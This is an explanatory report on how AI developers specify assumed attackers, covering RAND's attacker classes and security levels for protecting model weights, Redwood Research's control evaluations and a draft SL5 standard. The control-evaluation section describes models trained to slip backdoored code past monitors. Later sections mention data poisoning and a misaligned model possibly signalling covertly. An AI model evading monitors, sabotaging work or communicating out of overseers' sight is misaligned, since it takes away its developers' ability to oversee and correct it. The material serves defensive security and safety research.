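# Specifying the assumed adversary for securing AI model weights and for control evaluations

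## What an assumed adversary is and why developers state one

An assumed adversary is a written description of the attacker that a defence should withstand. Computer security specialists usually call it a threat model, and they write one because "secure" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the attacker. When a company that builds advanced AI models reports that its defences are good enough, the attacker it has in mind might be a teenager, a criminal gang, the intelligence service of a large state or the company's own AI model. Defences that stop a teenager would hardly slow an intelligence service. The meaning of "safe" also depends on the assumed adversary, since a measure that catches a clumsy model may miss a careful one.

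Published adversary statements for AI cover two situations. In one, someone tries to steal the model. In the other, the model may be working against its developer, and the developer wants to know whether its safety measures would still work.

### Theft of the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities. The research organisation RAND (2024) focused its security study on weights because they concentrate everything expensive about an AI model: the data, the research and above all the computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but to use a stolen copy must know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts, which the weights themselves may reveal) and have enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less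 than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

Theft also removes many of the developer's safeguards, because they are not part of the weights. On its own servers, the developer screens requests, watches for abuse and closes accounts, and it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

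States differ from criminals in more than budget. A criminal wants a return on each theft and will usually move on to an easier victim. Defenders therefore often rate a system by how much it would cost to break into, such as the hundreds of thousands of dollars needed to buy or develop a web browser exploit. RAND warns that this method fails for states with standing cyber forces. These states have already paid for their tools and teams and reuse them, so each additional operation costs them far less than the full price. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. States can also bribe or extort employees, place their own candidates in jobs and tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer.

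There is also little public evidence about the strongest attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a defender who reasons only from known breaches will underestimate the threat. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well on what weak attackers can do, but much less on what the strongest can. A developer therefore has to decide how capable to assume the strongest attackers are, with little data to go on. RAND's analysis makes a similar choice, mostly assuming a foreign state that works in secret. RAND notes that defense would be much harder for a company whose own government might use its powers against it.

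### The model as adversary

A control evaluation tests whether safety measures would hold if the AI model were trying to defeat them. A developer has reason to run one if nobody can rule out that the model is hostile, even if the developer doesn't believe it is.

Redwood Research, in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, describes a control evaluation as a game between two teams. The blue team sets up the safety measures, such as having a model the developer trusts check the work of the model under test. The red team plays the adversary by training the model under test to follow a plan for causing harm. The evaluators then count how often the plan succeeds. In an early Redwood experiment, the harm was a backdoor, a hidden flaw in code that the model wrote. Some of the backdoors got past every safety measure. Redwood took the share that got through as a cautious estimate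 of the risk and as a number for the blue team to reduce.

That success rate depends heavily on the red team's affordances, meaning what it may know, use or do. Redwood let the red team study the kinds of tasks the model would face, practise against the trusted model and calculate how often to attack, but did not let it see the particular tasks in the final test. The red team was therefore free to devise the best plan it could, but the model had to carry it out unaided on tasks it had not seen before. Broader permissions would probably have raised the success rate against the same safety measures. Affordances are a large part of the adversary statement in a control evaluation, and a success rate is hard to interpret without them.

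### The parts of a full statement

A statement of an assumed adversary must have six parts before someone else can test it. The example of a bicycle locked outside a railway station can illustrate all six.

| Part | What it settles | The bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and skill | Money, people, tools, time, expertise | One practised thief with hand tools and two minutes |
| Starting access | Where the attacker stands before the attack | At the public rack, like any passer-by, with no key |
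| Knowledge of the defences | What the attacker knows about the protection | The make of the lock and its usual weak points |
| Aim and asset | What the attacker wants, and from what | To ride the bicycle away, not to wreck it |
| Number of attempts | How many tries the defence must survive | One each working day for a year, about 250 |
| What counts as holding | The outcome the owner will accept | The bicycle is there every evening; scratches do not matter |

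Descriptions of an assumed adversary tend to include the attacker's tools but omit the number of attempts, which can matter more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of failing at least once in 250 attempts. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher where many operations are likely. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and defenders who notice an attempt may improve their defences. A careful description therefore also specifies whether the defender can see failed attempts and respond.

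The last row of the table also causes problems. When RAND's experts judged whether an attack would work, they counted it as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. They did not count breaking into an arbitrary company device if that brought the attacker no closer. A company that counted only completed thefts could report a much better record from the same events.

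RAND combines an attacker's funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into a single scale, which it uses to define five classes of attacking operation. It acknowledges that this is a simplification. The scale lets two companies quickly compare the adversaries they assume, but it fits some real attackers badly, such as a person with no money and a valid staff pass.

### "The enemy knows the system"

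Security engineers have had a standard answer for one of the six parts, knowledge of the defences, since the nineteenth century. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Redwood Research cites both in support of its approach to control, along with a story from the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. A former official at the National Security Agency's computer security centre had told Bellovin that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

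Defenders assume that an adversary knows the design but not the key because designs leak through staff, suppliers and published papers, often without the defender noticing, and a leaked key is far easier to replace than a leaked design. A company applying this principle to model weights would assume that the thief has studied its network but lacks the credentials. In Redwood's control evaluations, the unseen test tasks are roughly equivalent to the key. Redwood concedes that a developer may be much better able to control what its AI models learn than the United States was to control what reached the Kremlin, so assuming that the model has full knowledge may overstate the danger. Redwood counters that models can learn a good deal from their training data and from details they need for their work, and can guess which measures a sensible developer would use.

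### Precedents in industrial and nuclear security

Other industries described the assumed attacker in their standards long before AI companies did. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards, for the computer systems that run factories and power grids, grade protection in four levels according to who might violate it. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 4 covers deliberate ones by highly motivated attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources and specialist skills. US nuclear regulations have contained a "design basis threat" since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* explains this as a general description of the adversaries that a plant must defend against "with high assurance". The version in force in July 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes attackers with military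 training who are willing to die, know which equipment to look for and have help from inside. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water in several groups, and use vehicle bombs or a cyber attack. Sabotage and theft of nuclear material have separate entries, because a plant might stop one and not the other. In the Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the commissioners limited the threat to the largest adversary that a private guard force can reasonably face. The Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) also exempts plant owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including foreign governments. An AI company that undertakes to withstand the most capable states, which is the hardest part of protecting model weights, is therefore taking on a kind of opponent that US law leaves largely to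 the government in the case of reactors.

A recent dispute in the nuclear power industry shows that security requirements can change a lot while the description of the attacker stays the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat as the standard for plant security but drop many prescribed defences, including the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Owners would determine how many they need. The commission's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in its announcement that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected to the cuts, and also objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than the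 1979 Three Mile Island accident. If that reading is right, the proposal changes what counts as a successful defence, and comparing only the descriptions of the attacker would not reveal this.

### Why the statement should be public

Companies also have reasons to publish these assumptions. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share, but argues that a purely internal process is not enough when a theft would harm people outside the company. With such a process, one team's odd view of the threat could affect everybody. Policymakers who negotiate commitments with several companies also need to know how each company's measures translate into actual security. They cannot compare two promises of "strong protection" if one company has criminals in mind and the other has foreign intelligence services. The number of such promises is growing. In the second *International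 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. Where no law applies, outsiders often have little more than the published wording to hold a company to.

Publishing what a defence withstands also reveals its limits to stronger attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compromised by publishing the kind of attacker and keeping the particulars, such as the exact weapons and the size of the attacking force, in restricted documents. Critics of the 2007 rule called this secret rulemaking and said the government could change the real requirement without telling anyone. The Commission replied that the public text contained everything legally binding, and that members of the public had commented on attacker numbers and weapons without seeing the restricted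 papers. This was true, but some commenters wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001, and they had no way to learn what number the Commission had chosen. A general description lets outsiders argue about the type of attacker but not check whether the defence is sized to match.

Someone also has to test the defenses against the assumed adversary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991, using an attacking force modelled on the design basis threat. These drills closely resemble red team exercises. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported in April that plant owners will lead the drills by 2028 while the NRC observes.

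Redwood Research saw a similar use for a fixed adversary in control evaluations. A regulator could specify one test procedure with demanding assumptions built in, which would leave companies less room to claim safety based on evidence that nobody else can interpret. Redwood has since grown less hopeful about this, mainly because it doubts anyone will hold AI companies to so strict a standard, but also because the test still involves awkward judgements, such as which models to trust as monitors.

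## RAND's five classes of attacker and the security levels built on them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's study of weight theft (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), sorts attacking operations into five classes by their resources and lists the routes by which an attacker could reach the weights. It then reports experts' estimates of how likely each class is to succeed by each route, and defines five security levels, one for each class. A company that promises "security level 3" is promising to stop a particular class of attacker, and what that means in practice depends on the choices RAND made at every step.

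Most of the evidence is expert opinion. The team interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Fourteen therefore worked for the kind of company the levels would apply to. RAND reports that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly, and that not all support every recommendation. The team also used published research, government guidance and press reports, mainly to find real cases that supported its statements.

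### Five classes of operation

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each is defined by an upper limit on capability. OC1, for example, covers operations that are at most about as capable as one person with a little professional experience, a few days and $1,000. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions and extended the approach from weights to research know-how, so RAND was still using them in July 2026.

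| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
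| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Syndicate: major attack infrastructure, no access to the target. Insider: significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
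| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

The typical OC1 attacker is a hobbyist, or a more experienced hacker who attacks targets indiscriminately. OC2 covers many lone professionals. OC3 includes world-renowned criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 includes many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies, and OC5 contains only the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

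The budgets cover only the operation, not what the attacker already has. OC4's $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, is $100,000 each, which would pay for little beyond salaries. The operation is formidable because the state already has the tools, networks and legal cover. A new criminal group with the same $10 million would be much weaker, so the last column of the table matters at least as much as the budget.

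The classes describe operations, not the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but mount only a handful at OC5. A capable hacker group's operation is OC2 when it makes a half-hearted attempt on a low-priority target, and OC3 when it commits its best people for months. A company that says it can withstand "nation states" therefore hasn't specified whether it means OC4 or OC5, whose maximum budgets differ by a factor of 100.

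The class titles can also mislead. RAND treats each title as an intuitive example and says the definition overrides it. A criminal gang with 100 skilled members, $10 million and a state's protection would be an OC4 attacker, even though "cybercrime syndicates" appears in the title of OC3. A small country's intelligence service with ten hackers and a modest budget might rank no higher than OC3.

Each class can also do everything the classes below it can do. A company that can stop OC4 can therefore stop OC1, OC2 and OC3, so it can name one class instead of listing every attacker it has prepared for. RAND describes the boundaries as thresholds along a continuum, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million, which exceeds the OC3 ceiling, counts as OC4 even though it is much weaker than the strongest operation in that class.

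### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. It grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
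- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

RAND included an attack vector on its list for one of three reasons. For the vast majority, it found evidence that someone had used the vector successfully in the real world. Others, including several of the AI-specific vectors, were included because most of the experts who commented on them considered them new but likely. For a few, there was no public evidence, but several experts testified that attackers had used them. Outsiders cannot check these last entries, but without them the list would omit some of the methods that only a few states use, which a company needs to know about if it hopes to stop a state.

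The list covers only theft. RAND left out attacks unlikely to help a thief, such as tampering with a model's training data, so a company's security level does not indicate how well it is protected against sabotage.

RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack vector does not make up for weakness against another. In most cases, according to Nevo and colleagues, weakness against a single vector can be enough to compromise an organisation's security. A company with excellent network security may still lose its weights if a researcher has left a second, poorly protected copy on another server.

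### What a feasibility score means

With five classes and 38 vectors, RAND needed 190 estimates. It expressed each one as a score from 1 to 5, for which Nevo and colleagues give this key:

| Score | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 per cent |
| 2 | 20 to 40 per cent |
| 3 | 40 to 60 per cent |
| 4 | 60 to 80 per cent |
| 5 | More than 80 per cent |

The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores and then debated them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or in words. RAND therefore calls the final scores a "center of mass" of expert opinion and warns that they are not true averages.

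RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not carry out an attack when several of its members had already done so. Such evidence mostly raises scores, because a recorded attack shows that a class can carry it out, while a lack of recorded attacks doesn't show that it can't, especially when states keep most of their operations secret.

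Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly those of the lowest security level. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts were to assume that the company has that defence. Attackers should be less successful against a company with better security. RAND did not score attacks on well-defended companies, so its view that a given set of measures would stop a given class of attacker rests on the experts' general judgement of those measures.

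The estimate combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A class can therefore score low on an attack it could easily carry out but would rarely dare to. A score could also fall because the penalties for getting caught had risen, even if attackers' skill and the target's defences stayed the same.

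Each class contains very different attackers. RAND explained that a score refers to the attacker in the class most capable of the attack in question, but the note under the score table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The two readings could give quite different scores for a mixed class such as OC3. The first is probably right, because RAND gave the experts that explanation while they were scoring.

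The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked several of them, including those for all the AI-specific vectors, as likely to change very rapidly, so they may no longer hold.

### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to assign each protective measure to a security level. A measure against a particular attack vector is introduced at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that vector.

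Suppose an invented vector has these scores:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vector | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

OC1 and OC2 each have at most a 20 per cent chance of success, which RAND treats as infeasible for this purpose. OC3 has a 20 to 40 per cent chance and is the first class to score above 1, so RAND introduces measures against the vector at security level 3. Levels 4 and 5 also include these measures, because each level contains all the measures of the levels below it.

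The state attackers' scores of 5 don't affect this result, and raising OC3's score from 2 to 5 wouldn't either. If OC3 scored 1, however, the measures would move up to level 4. A company at level 3 might then have no measure aimed at this vector, even though a crime syndicate could have nearly a 20% chance of succeeding with it against an average company.

The boundary between 1 and 2 is therefore the only one that affects where a measure goes, and small differences of opinion can decide which side a score falls on. If three of five experts scored a vector 1 and the other two scored it 2, a plain average would be 1.4, which rounds to 1. The published score would not show that two of the five considered the attack feasible.

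Some vectors are feasible only for states. In the body of the study, RAND counts eight that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though the summary gives about a dozen. Under the rule, measures against these vectors first appear at level 4 or 5. A company could therefore meet every requirement of level 3 without having considered them, and RAND suspects that many companies are in this position.

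Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures work together and whether a system needs several layers of defence in case one fails, and it revised its lists after repeated rounds of expert comment. Some requirements do not follow from any individual score. For example, RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, partly because it expects states to have ways through individual layers that nobody else knows about.

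### How the odds change over repeated operations

The 20 per cent threshold looks less reassuring when an attacker can try again. By the formula given earlier, ten independent operations with a 20 per cent chance each have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). RAND's rule can therefore treat an attack as infeasible for a class even when ten separate attempts by members of that class are very likely to produce at least one success. RAND warns of this effect but gives no figures.

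A score of 1 covers everything from almost zero to 20 per cent, and the true figure within that range makes a great difference over time:

| Chance per operation | At least one success in 5 | In 10 | In 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 89 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 23 per cent | 40 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |

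All three attacks in this table would receive a score of 1. To keep the chance that at least one of ten operations succeeds down to 20 per cent, a defender would need to hold the chance of success per operation to about 2.2 per cent. RAND's scale is too coarse to show whether a company has achieved this.

How far the calculation applies to a real company depends on why the chance is 20 per cent. If it is because one company in five has a certain weakness, ten operations against the same company will mostly succeed or fail together, and the total chance stays close to 20 per cent. An attacker who tried ten different companies would still have an 89 per cent chance of getting into at least one. If success instead depends on luck each time, such as whether a particular employee notices something odd, the total chance from ten operations against one company is much closer to 89 per cent. RAND's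 scores do not distinguish between these two cases.

RAND counts each step closer to the weights as a success, and a theft may take several steps, so a score is not the chance that the weights are stolen. Three steps that each have a 60 per cent chance of success would all work only about 22 per cent of the time. But an attacker who fails on one route can try another, which makes theft more likely. RAND did not try to estimate the net effect.

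### The five security levels

RAND defines security levels SL1 to SL5 by the attacker classes. For each level, the table gives the strength of the claim of protection and a few of the measures RAND adds.

| Level | Attacker | What the system should do | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Likely thwart them | Multifactor login, encryption of the weights, a log of who accesses them |
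| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Likely thwart most of them | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Likely thwart them | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Likely thwart most of them | Isolated storage for the weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
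| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | Plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret material |

The wording is weaker at SL5. For the first four levels, RAND requires a system that "can likely thwart" the attacker. For SL5, it requires one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so a company could meet the definition without showing that its defences would probably hold. When RAND introduces the levels, it drops this qualification and describes an SL5 system simply as one that is protected from top-priority operations, which is a stronger standard than the full definition sets.

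RAND also does not attach percentages to "likely" or "most". A system that stopped 60 per cent of OC4 operations would stop most of them, but if two such operations targeted it independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. A company that adopts RAND's wording and wants outsiders to be able to check its claim would have to add its own figures, including how many operations it expects to face.

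RAND defines each security level by which attackers the system should stop. It pairs each definition with a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to stop them. A company could put every SL3 measure in place but do it so badly that a crime syndicate still gets in, while another could omit some of the measures and achieve the intended protection in a different way. A company that reports that it "meets SL3" could therefore mean either that it has completed the list or that it believes it can stop OC3 attackers. RAND presents the benchmarks as a rough guide for security teams and explicitly says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

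A claim to have reached a security level should also specify where the weights are. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. The same weights may be in several of these settings at once. Weights that are safe on an isolated research network may be much easier to reach on the servers that answer customers' requests.

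Each level takes much more money and effort to reach than the one before. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. At SL3, a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and control how they do it. SL4 makes work considerably less convenient and productive, and a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work early.

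The security level a model needs depends on what the model can do, how dangerous those abilities are and whether people can already get them elsewhere. RAND does not specify a level for any particular model.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, such as specialised hardware that would let people use a model without exposing its weights. RAND thought that developing and installing the critical measures might take around five years and would probably require help from national security agencies. It had avoided measures that needed novel research, so it saw the remaining work mainly as engineering and construction. Its experts disagreed much more about what SL4 and SL5 require than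 about the lower levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models. The design is a step towards SL5 but still some way from a working facility.

### What a single scale leaves out

Attackers differ in money, skill and access. One attacker clearly outranks another if it has at least as much of all three and more of at least one. A crime syndicate has more money and skill than a disgruntled researcher but less access, so neither outranks the other. This makes the ranking a partial order, whereas a single scale must place every attacker above, below or level with every other.

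RAND put syndicates and insiders in the same class, OC3, because a company has to invest about the same amount to defend robustly against either, although only some of the measures are the same. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both.

The trouble is that one score then has to represent two very different attackers. Because RAND scores the most capable member of a class, the OC3 score is the higher of the two. Two invented vectors show what happens:

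| Invented vector | Syndicate | Insider | OC3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in from the internet | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Misusing permission to work with the weights | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last column alone gives the impression of a single attacker who is good at both. Such an attacker could exist, for instance if a syndicate recruited a researcher, and a company that prepares for the combination will also be ready for either ability alone. The OC3 score is therefore a cautious basis for choosing defences, but it poorly describes the people a company is likely to encounter and does not show which of the two abilities a given measure addresses.

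The monotonic rule also applies to insider access. RAND's definition of OC4 mentions state resources but no existing access to the target company. However, OC4 includes every capacity of OC3, so it must include a senior researcher's access. A company aiming for SL4 should therefore assume that a state may already have someone inside.

RAND's scale includes no insiders below OC3. SL1 and SL2 therefore offer no assurance against an employee with no hacking skill and no money, even though that employee is weaker than an OC1 attacker in every respect except access. RAND acknowledges this gap and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

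The class definitions also do not specify how many operations a company will face or how much the attacker knows about its defences, though RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that some attackers have studied the system for longer than its developers have. RAND suggests that companies choose the class that best fits the threat they expect and then adjust their defences wherever the real threat differs. A company that makes such adjustments needs to publish them along with its level to describe its assumed adversary fully.

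RAND's scale loses the most information about a company that has dealt with only one kind of OC3 attacker. Although the SL3 definition refers to "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", the benchmark requires protection against both. A company that has spent heavily and can now stop the best criminal gangs is still at SL2 if any of several hundred employees could copy the weights. That is the same level as a company that can stop neither kind of attacker.

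## Later specifications: the SL5 Standard, research secrets and government rules

RAND's 2024 security levels describe how hard it should be to steal model weights. Later specifications assume the same attackers but cover other assets they might steal and more reasons they might attack. The most demanding is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for security level 5, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and made up of security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

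The SL5 Standard takes its assumed adversary almost word for word from RAND's OC5, which has 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure behind them. RAND's SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations, while Thiergart and colleagues omit "most" and describe systems that "could plausibly thwart" them. Taken literally, the new wording is stricter, but the standard is a preliminary draft and the change may not be deliberate. Like RAND, they don't specify how many operations an SL5 system should survive or what the attacker knows about the defences, although anyone can now read a good part of the design in the standard.

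The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is mainly concerned with companies that are close to automating their own AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the present path companies will probably reach that point before anyone achieves SL5. Secure buildings and chips take years to design, so version 0.1 covers only the measures that a company has to start early. Later versions will add most of the controls from existing US government baselines, so a company could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still be far from SL5.

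### A catalogue with the blanks filled in

The standard consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue serves many kinds of organisation, so its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues copy the original text, fill in some of the blanks with an OC5 attacker in mind, and add guidance. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 adds.

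| Control | Blank in the catalogue | What the SL5 Standard puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Double-door entrances that stop people slipping in behind staff | Where? | Every entrance to and exit from the protected areas |
| Equipment from different suppliers | For which components? | Network encryption devices, at least two from different suppliers on each link between sites |
| Repeat screening of staff | How often? | From every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs to every 13 for the most sensitive |
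| Tests of whether data can be smuggled out | How often? | Nothing: the company decides |

The standard leaves some important choices to companies, such as the limit on outgoing data. It places the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network that already has no outside connections, and hardware caps how fast data can leave the enclave. The cap should prevent even an undetected intruder from getting the whole file out in time. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *r* bytes per second, a full copy needs at least *S*/*r* seconds. At one megabyte per second, an intruder could copy out a hypothetical one-terabyte model in under twelve days, but OC5 attackers can spend years. Making the copy take three years would require a cap of about 10.6 kilobytes per second on all outgoing traffic combined.

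Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap. They tell companies to set it according to the size of the model and their own view of the threat, and they list the thresholds among their open questions. The hardware specification therefore depends on how long the attacker is assumed to persist, which RAND and the task force both give only as "years". If one company read "years" as two and another read it as ten, their caps would differ by a factor of five.

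### From theft to sabotage

Such a cap works because weights are enormous, and it would barely slow someone stealing research. At 10.6 kilobytes per second, three pages of notes would get out in about a second. The standard nevertheless covers research as well as weights. Its protected assets are:

- models whose abilities pass a threshold that the company sets
- research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models
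- inputs, such as training data, which an attacker could poison or use to plant a backdoor
- outputs, from which a rival could train its own model or work out how the original was made.

The SL5 Standard aims to protect the confidentiality of these assets (nobody unauthorised reads them), their integrity (nobody tampers with them) and their availability (they keep working). RAND's 2024 levels cover only theft, so the task force's version of SL5 is considerably broader.

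In *Security*, a conference talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued that weights still need guarding once a rival state has equally good models, because that is when sabotage becomes most attractive. If two countries are level and AI begins to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a setback of days, weeks or months decides who leads. Covert tampering that makes research go only slightly worse might be enough, since it could waste a victim's resources for a long time before anyone noticed. Thiergart was reasoning from incentives and gave no example of a state sabotaging an AI model. The argument is also much weaker if automated research speeds up progress only gradually.

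*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's weight study, gives a reason why companies might neglect the threat of sabotage even if they believe it is real. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

Preventing theft mostly requires a company to control what goes out, but preventing sabotage also requires it to control what comes in, and this is where the draft is weakest. The standard requires all outside data to be held in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting malicious content is an unsolved research problem, and that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, which include the one the standard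 assumes. An SL5 facility would therefore have a hard physical limit on the theft of weights but a much weaker defence against poisoned data, and a company that claimed SL5 would have to say whether it meant protection against theft or against sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for it.

### How the aim changes the building

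Under the SL5 Standard, people may store or process SL5-protected information only in areas called "Red Zones". The rules for these areas draw on ICD 705, the directive US intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive material. Red Zones have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, intrusion alarms and shielding against the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. The standard bans windows unless a safety code requires them.

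How much of the directive applies depends on the adversary's aim. One subset of the rules is for a company that prioritizes preventing the theft of weights and cryptographic keys. A company that also worries about sabotage, AI models acting on their own or the theft of research has to apply a different subset. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which rules belong to each subset, but soundproofing shows why the two would differ. An eavesdropper could learn a training method from a few sentences of conversation but could not get a terabyte of weights that way, so soundproofing protects research far more than weights. Shielded computer racks are useful in both cases, because a state could pick up signals that leak from the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues also consider it possible that an advanced model would use such signals to communicate in secret.

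Two companies could thus plan for the same 1,000-person adversary and build different defenses. The choice is also hard to reverse, since these requirements were chosen because a company cannot retrofit them at short notice. A company that builds only against weight theft and later decides that its research is the more valuable target may have to rebuild.

The standard is stricter than government practice on cabling. Ordinary secure facilities need physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, but SL5 requires them for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a weight enclave. The standard is looser on certification, because the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. The standard lists as an open question how much assurance this provides compared with government accreditation.

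### Vetting staff without a government

The SL5 Standard also leaves open whether a private company can screen its staff well enough. An OC5 attacker can place its own candidates in jobs. Intelligence agencies guard against this with security clearances, which a company cannot issue. The standard describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's disclosure form but checked only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their referees.

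Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is sufficient for the adversary they describe. To compensate, they avoid relying on any one person. Two people with top-level approval must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and two people must authorise critical operations on the weights. This helps against one planted employee but much less against two who work together. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

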